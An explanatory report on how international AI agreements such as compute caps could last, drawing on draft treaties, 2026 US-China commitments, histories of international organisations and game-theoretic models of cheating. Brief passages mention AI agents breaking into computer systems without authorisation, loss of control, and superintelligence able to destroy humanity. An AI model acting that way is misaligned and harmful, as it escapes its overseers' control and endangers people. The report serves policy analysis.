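# How International AI Agreements Could Last: Why Compliance Erodes and What Keeps Regimes from Collapsing

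## What would an AI agreement have to keep stable, and what exists today?

In an international AI agreement, governments promise one another to limit, oversee or report on the development and use of artificial intelligence. Proposals range from an emergency hotline between two governments to a worldwide ban on training more capable systems. The ambitious ones would have to hold between rivals who distrust each other, in some versions for decades. No agreement this ambitious has taken effect yet, so to judge how well one would last, researchers have to rely on draft designs, the limited commitments governments have made so far, and the histories of treaties on weapons, ozone, trade and finance.

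Most proposals focus on the training of new AI models. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To train it, computers run the model on vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its performance. The total number of arithmetic steps this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is called the training compute, and more of it has tended to produce more capable models. Running a finished model is called inference. Both training and inference need specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives two reasons for treaties to target training compute. It roughly indicates how capable, and so how risky, a model may be, and the chips it requires are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors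 can count them and governments can withhold them. Proposed treaties therefore usually centre on a compute cap, a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system.

### What "lasting" means

Suppose a group of states bans every training run above 10^24 FLOP. The *regime* consists of the treaty, the body that counts the chips, the national laws that apply the limit to companies, and the reporting routines. *Compliance* is behaviour that matches the ban, whatever the reason for it. A country with too few chips to train at that scale complies, but not because of the treaty. *Defection* is breaking the agreement to gain an advantage over those who keep it, as when a government trains a larger model in a secret data centre. *Circumvention* is getting around the ban without clearly breaking it. A laboratory might divide one forbidden run into several, each just under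 the cap and each continuing from the model that the previous run produced, so that no single run breaks the rule. *Withdrawal* is leaving the agreement lawfully. A state might give twelve months' notice, wait, and then train whatever it likes. *Breakout* is a rush from compliance to the forbidden capability. A state that has kept every rule might expel the inspectors and use its declared chips for a banned run, betting that it will finish before anyone can respond.

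Defection and breakout call for different remedies. Better inspection deters defection, but it doesn't stop a state from openly leaving the agreement, even one that has never cheated.

An agreement's legal text, the organisation that administers it and the restraint itself can each last or fail without the others. A treaty can stay in force after its inspectorate has lost the money or the access to do its job. An inspectorate can keep operating after its cap on compute has stopped restraining anyone, because better methods now reach the same capability with less. Restraint can even hold where the text does not apply. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, yet it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *An International Agreement to Prevent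 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes copying this precedent for AI. North Korea, by contrast, left the treaty and built nuclear weapons, while the treaty and the IAEA carried on. For anyone worried about dangerous AI, restraint is the goal, and the text and the organisation matter because they are the known ways of producing it.

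### What proposed agreements would restrict

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects artificial superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. They use the term to mean AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would stop anyone from building it until the danger has passed, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead, and other states would join partly for access to AI chips, which members would deny to outsiders. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the treaty's definitions.

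The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must submit its code and data for review beforehand and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. The main cap is deliberately low, and would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

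To back up the caps, each member would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private owners. At realistic efficiency, 16 of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. A cheat with an unmonitored cluster of this size could reach 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week but would need about two years to reach the forbidden level of 10^24. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the Council could limit yearly production so that no member builds up a stock for a breakout.

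The draft's most contentious part restricts research. A cap on compute alone would leave developers free to improve their algorithms, so the draft also restricts work on more efficient general training methods, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would still be allowed. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think this restriction is enforceable because few people can do the work, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide.

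One weak point in the agreement's stability is its voting rule. In an emergency the Director-General can tighten a cap immediately, but the new limit lapses after thirty days unless the whole Council approves it. A cap that needs regular tightening therefore depends on Washington and Beijing agreeing repeatedly, and either can block a change by withholding consent. MIRI's reason for such a small council is that fewer parties can amend the rules faster, but this is true only while the two governments want the same thing.

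The other worry is breakout. The draft allows chips to remain, under monitoring, so that people can keep using existing AI. If states dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving the others ample time to intervene. Scher and colleagues judged the benefits of existing AI worth the shorter warning, partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much AI research themselves. Models have improved a lot since then. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can do much of this research, an agreement must control inference as well as training, which means more intrusive inspection.

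Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder, "conditional" AI safety treaty. Crossing a compute threshold would trigger rigorous oversight instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and its internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test models, could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. It is unclear where the threshold should sit. The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread.

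Members would give up much less under the conditional treaty than under the MIRI draft, so they would have less reason to leave. But the restraint it imposes depends on expert judgement, and the experts' tools are weak. Britain's AI institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A government under pressure to let a national champion continue could dispute an auditor's finding far more easily than a count of computing operations. However, a limit based on that count goes out of date even while every member complies with it.

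### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No agreement between governments limits how large a model anyone may train, how many chips anyone may own or what anyone may research. Governments have made five weaker commitments.

| Commitment | Legally binding? | On whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (opened for signature September 2024) | Yes, once in force; not yet in force | Those that ratify: so far the European Union | A conference of the parties, which has yet to start work |
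| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | No | Leaders from 20 countries and the EU | Nobody |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | No | Six American companies | Outside auditors, whom the companies are to hire |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | No | The two governments | Nobody |
| Shenzhen understandings (November 2026) | No | The two presidents | Nobody |

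The convention is the only treaty among them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation distinct from the EU, created it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It contains no compute cap. According to LexBlog, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state of the Council. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the convention could not have come into force before February 2027.

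A signature still has some legal weight, because signatories must not act to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis is the basis of Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), calls the result "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a treaty but so far mainly lets governments show where they stand. Ratification would activate the conference of the parties, which would interpret the text and monitor its application but would be neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. Portfolio suggests that this prospect may be one reason governments hesitate. Entry into force would not change much for the most advanced systems. Private companies build them, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. Parties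 can choose to apply its principles to companies, as Norway has declared it will.

Most of the states that want more than this don't have the leading laboratories. In September 2026, alongside the UN General Assembly, 22 political leaders launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, the leaders want companies to publish safety protocols backed by mandatory testing and outside review, and governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also ask the UN to consider a body, modeled on the IAEA, that could set standards and verify compliance. Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya signed, but the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Britain did not.

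The US government's own accord is with industry. President Trump signed it at the end of September with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI, and called it "morally binding". Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official of the committee that vets foreign investment in the United States. That committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord doesn't meet that standard, because its signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord has since become a little firmer. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside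 auditors by the end of the month. That is more checking than any of the agreements between states provides, though a company that missed the deadline would still break no law.

Any serious cap would need both the American and Chinese governments. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their nearly matching statements. Neither government accepted any limit on development. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

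Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would owe the other. Experts who spoke to VOA, the American international broadcaster, gave different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would count an AI agent's unauthorised entry into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in that did no lasting damage would therefore count under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's. Triolo added that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot share information it doesn't have. He also said the channel's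 durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. But Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, and Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written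 statement from the talks includes the military understanding. China's foreign ministry spoke only of keeping AI under human control and, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out, named no limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.

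A dispute over computer chips has since shown that the leaders' understandings settle little. Washington tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips in the same month, and China's commerce ministry replied that the new rules violated what the two presidents had agreed. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* explains that the ministry meant the trade truce, not the guardrails. For now, Beijing has kept its side of the truce and held its countermeasures in reserve. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Florida in December.

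## How often do international organisations and treaties fail?

The AI commitments that governments made in 2026 are too new to have a track record, but international organisations have one that goes back two centuries. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) found that of 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, 218, or 39%, had ceased to exist by 2015. Political scientists had tended to assume that organisations rarely disappear, because founding one takes difficult negotiation, members adapt their laws and routines to it, and its staff look for new tasks when the old ones run out.

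### Which organisations die

The dataset covers bodies with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organisation as dead if it ended in any of five ways, but not if it only changed its name or headquarters. A successor with a different membership, mandate or function replaced 61 organisations, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. Members dissolved another 58, including the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact in 1991. Forty-eight fell into disuse, meaning they were inactive for more than ten years, and 40 merged with or became part of another organisation. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired.

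The 39% figure overstates how often cooperation stopped, because another body usually carried on some of the work after a succession or merger. Dissolution, disuse and expiry ended 110 organisations, about 20% of all those founded.

The international organisations that died had lasted 23 years on average, and 51% of them died within two decades of their founding. This average doesn't predict how long a new organisation will last, because it leaves out all the survivors. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

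Eilstrup-Sangiovanni first compared death rates across decades and types of organisation, then used a survival analysis to separate the effects of different features. The method, a Cox proportional hazards model, estimates the risk that an organisation which has reached a given age will die next:

risk at age t = baseline risk at age t × e^(βx)

Here x is a feature, such as a security mandate, and β is its estimated effect on the risk. β is positive if the feature raises the risk and negative if it lowers it.

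The "security" category includes alliances, collective security bodies and disarmament organisations. If an organisation with a successor counts as having survived, security bodies died at about 1.8 times the rate of economic ones (β = 0.581), and technical and scientific bodies died at less than half the economic rate (β = −0.754). If a succession counts as a death, the gap between security and economic bodies shrinks and is no longer statistically significant. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that security organisations end when a political upheaval removes their purpose, so nobody wants a replacement. Members of a technical body usually still need its service, and replace the organisation because they could not reform it.

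By this classification, the inspectorate for a compute cap would be a security body, while an organisation that only set standards for testing AI models would be a technical one. But being technical gives an organisation little protection if its subject has military value. Armies moved by rail, so France and Germany fought for control of a conference founded in 1882 to standardise European railways. The conference formally survived the First World War, but it was practically deadlocked after 1914 and dissolved in 1938.

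Of the global organisations, 28% had died, compared with 41% of the regional ones. The model estimates that European bodies were seven times as likely to die as global ones, but the raw percentages are safer to rely on. Nearly all global organisations are open to any state, so it is hard to separate the effect of geography from that of the membership rules. The difference between regional and global organisations is also no longer statistically significant if organisations replaced by a successor are counted as surviving.

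Each additional member state is associated with about a 3% lower risk of an organisation's death. Some of this may be reverse causation, because successful organisations attract members. The evidence on mandates is weaker. "General purpose" organisations, which work in several fields such as trade and defence, died less often than economic ones, but the difference was significant only at a lenient statistical threshold. The same model also measured the range of issues each organisation covers, and those of medium scope did somewhat better than broad ones, which does not support the idea that breadth protects organisations.

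### What kills them

International organisations cease to exist more often around political upheavals. In the 1940s, 29% of them did so. The rate was 5% in the 1980s and rose to 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. Of the 47 organisations that existed when the First World War began, 16 were gone by 1929, including nine of the 12 European bodies and both of the security bodies, but only two of the 19 technical ones. The survivors had 14 members on average, compared with seven for the organisations that disappeared.

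A follow-up study, *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), compared organisations' death rates in calmer periods and in periods when power shifted quickly between states or economies collapsed.

| Period | Non-technical organisations that died | Technical organisations that died |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 (First World War and aftermath) | 46% | 11% |
| 1929–1938 (Great Depression) | 24% | 29% |
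| 1939–1949 (Second World War and aftermath) | 38% | 16% |
| 1968–1978 (relative calm) | 12% | 6% |
| 1989–1998 (end of the Cold War) | 18% | 9% |

Technical bodies did worse than other organisations only in the Depression, probably because governments ran short of money. Young organisations were especially vulnerable in wartime, and 55% of those less than ten years old died between 1939 and 1949, about twice the overall rate. Small size mattered more in calm years. The organisations that died between 1968 and 1978 had eight members on average, against 28 for the survivors, while in the 1940s the two groups were nearly the same size. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also expected a broad remit and strong central powers to protect an organisation, but found no clear benefit from either in the two periods examined closely.

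The European Commission for the Danube shows why an organisation's strong powers may not be enough to keep it alive. It collected tolls, borrowed on private markets and issued binding rules without its members' approval. These powers got it through several crises before Germany stopped cooperating in 1936 and declared it dissolved in 1940. After the war the Soviet Union, which controlled the votes of all but one of the states along the river, refused to restore the commission on Western terms. The commission's authority depended on access to the river, as an AI inspectorate's would depend on access to data centres.

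The Bank for International Settlements looked even weaker. Seven countries founded it in 1930, mainly to handle German reparations for the First World War, and the payments ended two years later. In 1944 the conference that created the International Monetary Fund called for the bank's liquidation because it had helped Germany during the Second World War. But the bank's statute also gave it the task of promoting cooperation between central banks, and European central bankers lobbied to keep the bank open. It also earned its own income, and it still operates today.

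### Organisations that survive without working

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures measure whether an organisation exists, not whether it achieves anything. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed at free trade among their members. Gray classified each organisation every year, so an organisation could move between categories. It was "alive" if it met and its members traded at least as much as their economies, distance, languages and colonial ties would predict. It was a "zombie" if it met but its members traded less than predicted, and "dead" if it had no recorded activity. Across the period, about 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

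By this measure, most of the organisations that failed did so without disappearing. Counting only those that disappeared would give a failure rate of 10%, even though nearly half were falling short. That count would also treat an AI agreement as a survivor if its council kept meeting while members trained whatever models they liked.

Gray's test can also misjudge an organisation's performance. Trade can fall short because of a war that no secretariat could have prevented, or reach the predicted level because of some other agreement. The test can overlook success outside trade, too. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little in trade, but from 1990 it turned to security and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Gray finds that staff quality and independence help to explain which organisations stay alive.

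Inactivity isn't always failure either. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, held no full meeting for 18 years and then resumed in 2012. Gray (2026) argues in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, that an organisation which merely keeps meeting can preserve legal authority and institutional memory until its members want to use them again. Some security bodies may even be dormant by design. Activity would be a poor test of the new US-China channel for AI incidents, which could stay silent for years simply because nothing serious had happened. Restraint is easier to judge by behaviour. For a compute cap, that means counting the forbidden training runs that took place and estimating how many the agreement prevented, since nobody can observe the prevented runs directly.

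### Why states seldom leave security treaties that often die

*Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a 2022 dissertation by Bang-Jensen, identified more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019 from treaties in the UN's archive. States left economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than security ones. Like the deaths of organisations, withdrawals peaked during global transitions such as decolonisation and the end of the Cold War.

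The total is less alarming than it sounds because it covers a century and a very large number of treaties. For formal organisations alone, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas report a much smaller total in Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, with 387 withdrawals from 90 of 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022. In an average year about one country in 50 left an organisation, and the rate has not been rising. Withdrawal is also not always a sign of decay. The countries most prone to leave treaties include Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all heavily committed to international cooperation. Bang-Jensen found that countries with strong women's and workers' rights were more likely to leave early labour conventions that had restricted women's work in the name of protecting women.

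States rarely leave security treaties, yet security organisations often die. Both findings can be true because the two studies count different events. A withdrawal is one state's departure from a treaty that usually continues without it, while a death ends the organisation for every member. Suppose ten alliances have ten members each. Over 30 years, five of the alliances dissolve by common consent and one state leaves another alliance. Half the alliances have died, but only one of the 100 memberships has ended in withdrawal. Now suppose ten labour conventions have 50 members each, and over the same period there are 25 withdrawals but every convention stays in force. The withdrawal rate is 5%, compared with 1% for the alliances.

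The two studies also cover different agreements. Bang-Jensen's count includes treaties that never had a secretariat, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's dataset leaves out. A durable arms control treaty without an organisation can therefore lower the withdrawal rate for security agreements without affecting the death rate of organisations.

Members of an alliance may also leave together for political reasons. While the threat lasts, it is dangerous for one member to leave by itself, and once the threat has gone, none of them needs the alliance. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, an American-led pact against communism, dissolved in the 1970s after the United States and China improved relations. If AI agreements follow this pattern, a long period without withdrawals will be weak evidence of stability. The parties to an agreement capping compute might all stay for years, then abandon it together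 when they stop believing in the danger or when the balance of power changes.

### Do these rates apply to AI?

The 39% figure should not be read as the probability that an AI agreement will fail, partly because of selection. Gray cites research arguing that states mostly join organisations that ask them to do what they would have done anyway. The hardest proposals never become organisations, so they cannot be counted as failures. After the Second World War, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, so it appears in no count of failed organisations.

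How much selection matters for AI depends on how an agreement comes about. If Washington and Beijing sign only a cap that both already want, their agreement will have been selected in the same way as the historical ones. It might then last but barely affect what either country does, for example because the cap is higher than either planned to go. If they sign a strict cap in alarm after an accident, they will have promised more than states normally do, and the historical death rate may understate the risk that the agreement fails.

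Bilateral agreements are a larger gap in the data, because the datasets on organisations require at least three members. The most important AI understandings so far involve only the United States and China. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had two parties and no permanent headquarters, so its expiry in February 2026 does not count as the death of an organisation. Bang-Jensen's source is broader, but it contains only registered treaties, so it omits unwritten understandings such as the one from Shenzhen.

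Adding members to a US-China agreement would not necessarily make it as durable as large organisations have been. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni explains that a trade organisation with 150 members can lose a few without serious harm. But losing either of the two countries with the leading laboratories would seriously damage a compute cap, even one with 150 members, so in practice it would be as fragile as a bilateral agreement. It would also be new and concerned with security, and in the past both new organisations and security organisations have had higher death rates.

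Upheaval is the main reason international organisations end. The wars and depressions that destroyed them mostly began outside the organisations themselves. An AI agreement could be different, because advanced AI could shift power between states, and the technology the agreement is supposed to control might therefore produce the shock that ends it. An effective cap would reduce this risk and a cap with gaps would increase it, but historical rates of failure can't show which effect would be larger.

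Comparable cases are also scarce. The 100% death rate for security bodies in the First World War is based on only two organisations. Many researchers therefore look for guidance in the history of nuclear weapons, which also involved a technology with civilian and military uses, rivalry between great powers and the possibility of global catastrophe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from this history.

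Critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead its development, software is hard to detect, and governments disagree about the danger in a way they did not after Hiroshima. Even the comparison between AI chips and uranium, on which many proposals rest, has limits, because chips emit no radiation that could reveal a hidden stock. Once someone releases a trained model's parameters, others can copy them, a form of proliferation with no nuclear equivalent.

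Hatz replies that the nuclear analogy can be useful without a close match. It provides concepts such as deterrence and stability, shows that governments once seriously considered very ambitious controls, and offers warnings, including about methods that would fail for AI because the technologies differ. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but we can't use a single case to predict how often such regimes survive.

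Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded because, by then, each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons away from everyone else. They doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers hold similar views of what stability requires and what they would gain from mutual restraint.

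## When is keeping an agreement in each party's own interest?

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI. An agreement between them has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given how the other would react to a breach. The economist Scott Barrett argues that environmental treaties work when their terms make them self-enforcing. Whether an AI agreement could be self-enforcing depends mostly on how much a party can gain by cheating before the other finds out, and on whether the other can still respond by then.

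### How the threat of collapse deters cheating

Suppose two governments have agreed to a compute cap. Each gets a payoff c in every year that both keep the cap. A government that secretly breaks it gets a larger payoff, d, each year until the other notices. The agreement then collapses, both governments race, and each gets p in every later year. Both governments do worse in a race than under the cap, so d > c > p. A government that keeps the cap while the other cheats gets less than p.

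If the game lasted only one year, both would cheat, because neither could be punished afterwards. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating.

Repetition gives cheating a later cost. How much that cost matters today depends on δ, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much next year's payoff counts compared with the same payoff this year. With δ = 0.9, next year's payoff counts for 90% of its value and the following year's for 81%. Let L be the detection lag in years. A government that always complies can expect a total of

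c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ).

A government that starts cheating today gets d for L years and p from then on, which comes to

d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L p/(1 − δ).

Compliance is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives c ≥ d − δ^L(d − p), which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The left side is the weight a government gives today to a punishment that begins L years from now. The right side compares what a government gains each year from cheating with what it loses each year once the other party catches it.

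Suppose c = 3, d = 5, p = 1 and δ = 0.9. The right side is then 2/4 = 0.5, and the agreement can survive a detection lag of up to about 6.6 years, because 0.9^6.6 ≈ 0.5. If successful cheating is worth 20 instead of 5, the right side rises to 17/19 ≈ 0.89, and the maximum lag falls to about one year. These payoffs are invented, but for any payoffs ranked in the same order, a larger gain from cheating requires faster detection.

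Even when the condition holds, the agreement may not survive. If each government expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, and that outcome is stable too.

### How an agreement that is sound at signing can fail later

In AI the prize is unlikely to stay the same. If detection takes two years and the other numbers are as in the first example, the condition holds as long as d is below about 11.5. If d starts at 5 and grows by 25% a year as the technology improves, the agreement is safe for three years and fails in the fourth.

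| Years since signing | Payoff from cheating (d) | Longest tolerable lag, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 1.9 |

Nobody has broken a rule and the inspectors are as good as they ever were. Cheating has simply become worth more.

Both governments can do this arithmetic when they sign. Suppose they are certain that the agreement will collapse in year four. A government that begins cheating in year two won't be caught until year four, when it would have dropped to p anyway, so the threat of collapse doesn't deter it. Both should therefore expect cheating from year two, and by the same reasoning the threat doesn't deter cheating from the day of signing either. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives the general result that if the players know how many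 rounds a prisoner's dilemma will last, they defect in every round. An honest government also has a reason to leave early, because once it expects the other to cheat, it does better to leave openly and get p than to be the only one holding back.

In practice nobody knows when an agreement will end, and an uncertain end does less damage than a known one. Suppose that each year an outside event has a 10% chance of ending the agreement, whatever the parties do. Next year's benefit then counts for 0.81 of its value, which is the annual discount factor of 0.9 multiplied by the 0.9 chance that the agreement survives. This halves the tolerable lag in the first example, from 6.6 years to 3.3. So the political upheavals that have ended many international organisations can weaken compliance before they happen, if governments expect them.

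The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how an agreement could fail even if the prize never grew. In Gan's model, a leader and a follower six months behind both pause AI development for 36 months, while their available computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that cheated on the first day would need 12 months to catch the halted leader, twice its original lag, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. After a year of compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it could put far more chips into a secret programme. The capability gap would be the same after two years, but the leader would have less than half as long to respond.

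A shorter response time requires more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than either government gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these figures don't predict how long a real treaty would last. The rise in monitoring costs over time is easier to trust, since it happens because chips accumulate during the pause. A limit on chip production, which MIRI's draft treaty would allow, should slow that rise.

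In this example, inspectors at the start of the pause need only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time, because a government loses much more if it is caught than it gains if it cheats successfully. But this deters only a government that calculates correctly. One that misjudged the odds and cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of succeeding.

Gan also finds that agreements between near equals are harder to sustain. A follower six months behind but with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement to hold at the example's monitoring cost. A Lawfare article argues that the closer a race for powerful military technology is, the more sense a truce makes, because it preserves the existing balance of power. Both can be right, since near equals may gain the most from an agreement even though they have the least time to detect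 violations.

### If the first to superintelligence wins for good

So far the cheat has always ended up in a race after being caught. A government that reached superintelligence before anyone noticed might never face that punishment. Let q be the chance that a cheat wins permanently before detection and keeps the payoff d for good. The condition for compliance becomes

(1 − q) × δ^L ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

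With the first example's payoffs, a one-in-four chance of permanent victory cuts the tolerable lag from 6.6 years to 3.8. At one in two, no lag is short enough to deter cheating. If victory is worth 20 a year, a chance of just over one in ten makes every later punishment useless. This is the strongest argument that AI agreements can't enforce themselves, and it holds even if governments are neither reckless nor short-sighted.

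Abraham and colleagues get a similar result for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their repeated game, AGI may arrive in any round, and its arrival ends the game. When each country has to stick to one strategy throughout, the temptation to race counts in proportion to the odds that AGI arrives in the current round. Those odds are one to nine if the chance of arrival is 10% and one to one if it is 50%, so the same temptation counts nine times as much at 50% as at 10%.

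Sytsma and Moon (2026) argue in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* that detecting cheating achieves less as rivals come to believe that AGI is near, because less time remains to punish it. They recommend that governments set up, well in advance, penalties and rewards that would still apply after AGI arrives. Root (2026) models the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible in these models only when Root adds catastrophic risks that build up over time.

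Winning the race to AGI may not bring permanent victory. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. If the loser can still destroy the winner's cities, the winner can't dictate terms, and the loser can still retaliate against cheating. An agreement would then be easier to keep, but the case for a drastic one would be weaker, since less would depend on who came first.

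### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Racing may also endanger the country that does it. If the danger is great enough, each government prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same, and races only out of fear that the other will. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Unlike a prisoner's dilemma, it has a stable cooperative outcome even if the players meet only once. Boris Babic and Brian Wong write in Fortune (2026) that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

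Abraham and colleagues work out where one game turns into the other. Two countries each choose between a cautious and an accelerated route to AGI. The first to arrive gets A and the second gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also imposes an expected cost on both, through misuse, war or loss of control; call it K. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

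(½ − x)(A − B) > K

and a trust dilemma if K is larger than the left side, which is what a country expects to gain by racing against a cautious rival. Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, so that the expected gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The table gives one country's expected payoff when K is slightly below that figure and when it is slightly above.

| | K = 2 (prisoner's dilemma) | K = 3 (trust dilemma) |
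|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| It races, the rival is cautious | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Both race | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| It is cautious, the rival races | 1.6 | 0.6 |

An agreement can move the parties into a trust dilemma without changing anyone's view of the danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for building treaty controls into AI chips, suggests judging agreements by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the race. If an agreement cut a lone racer's chance of winning from 80% to 70%, the expected gain from racing would fall to 1.6. The countries would then be in a trust dilemma even if K were only 2.

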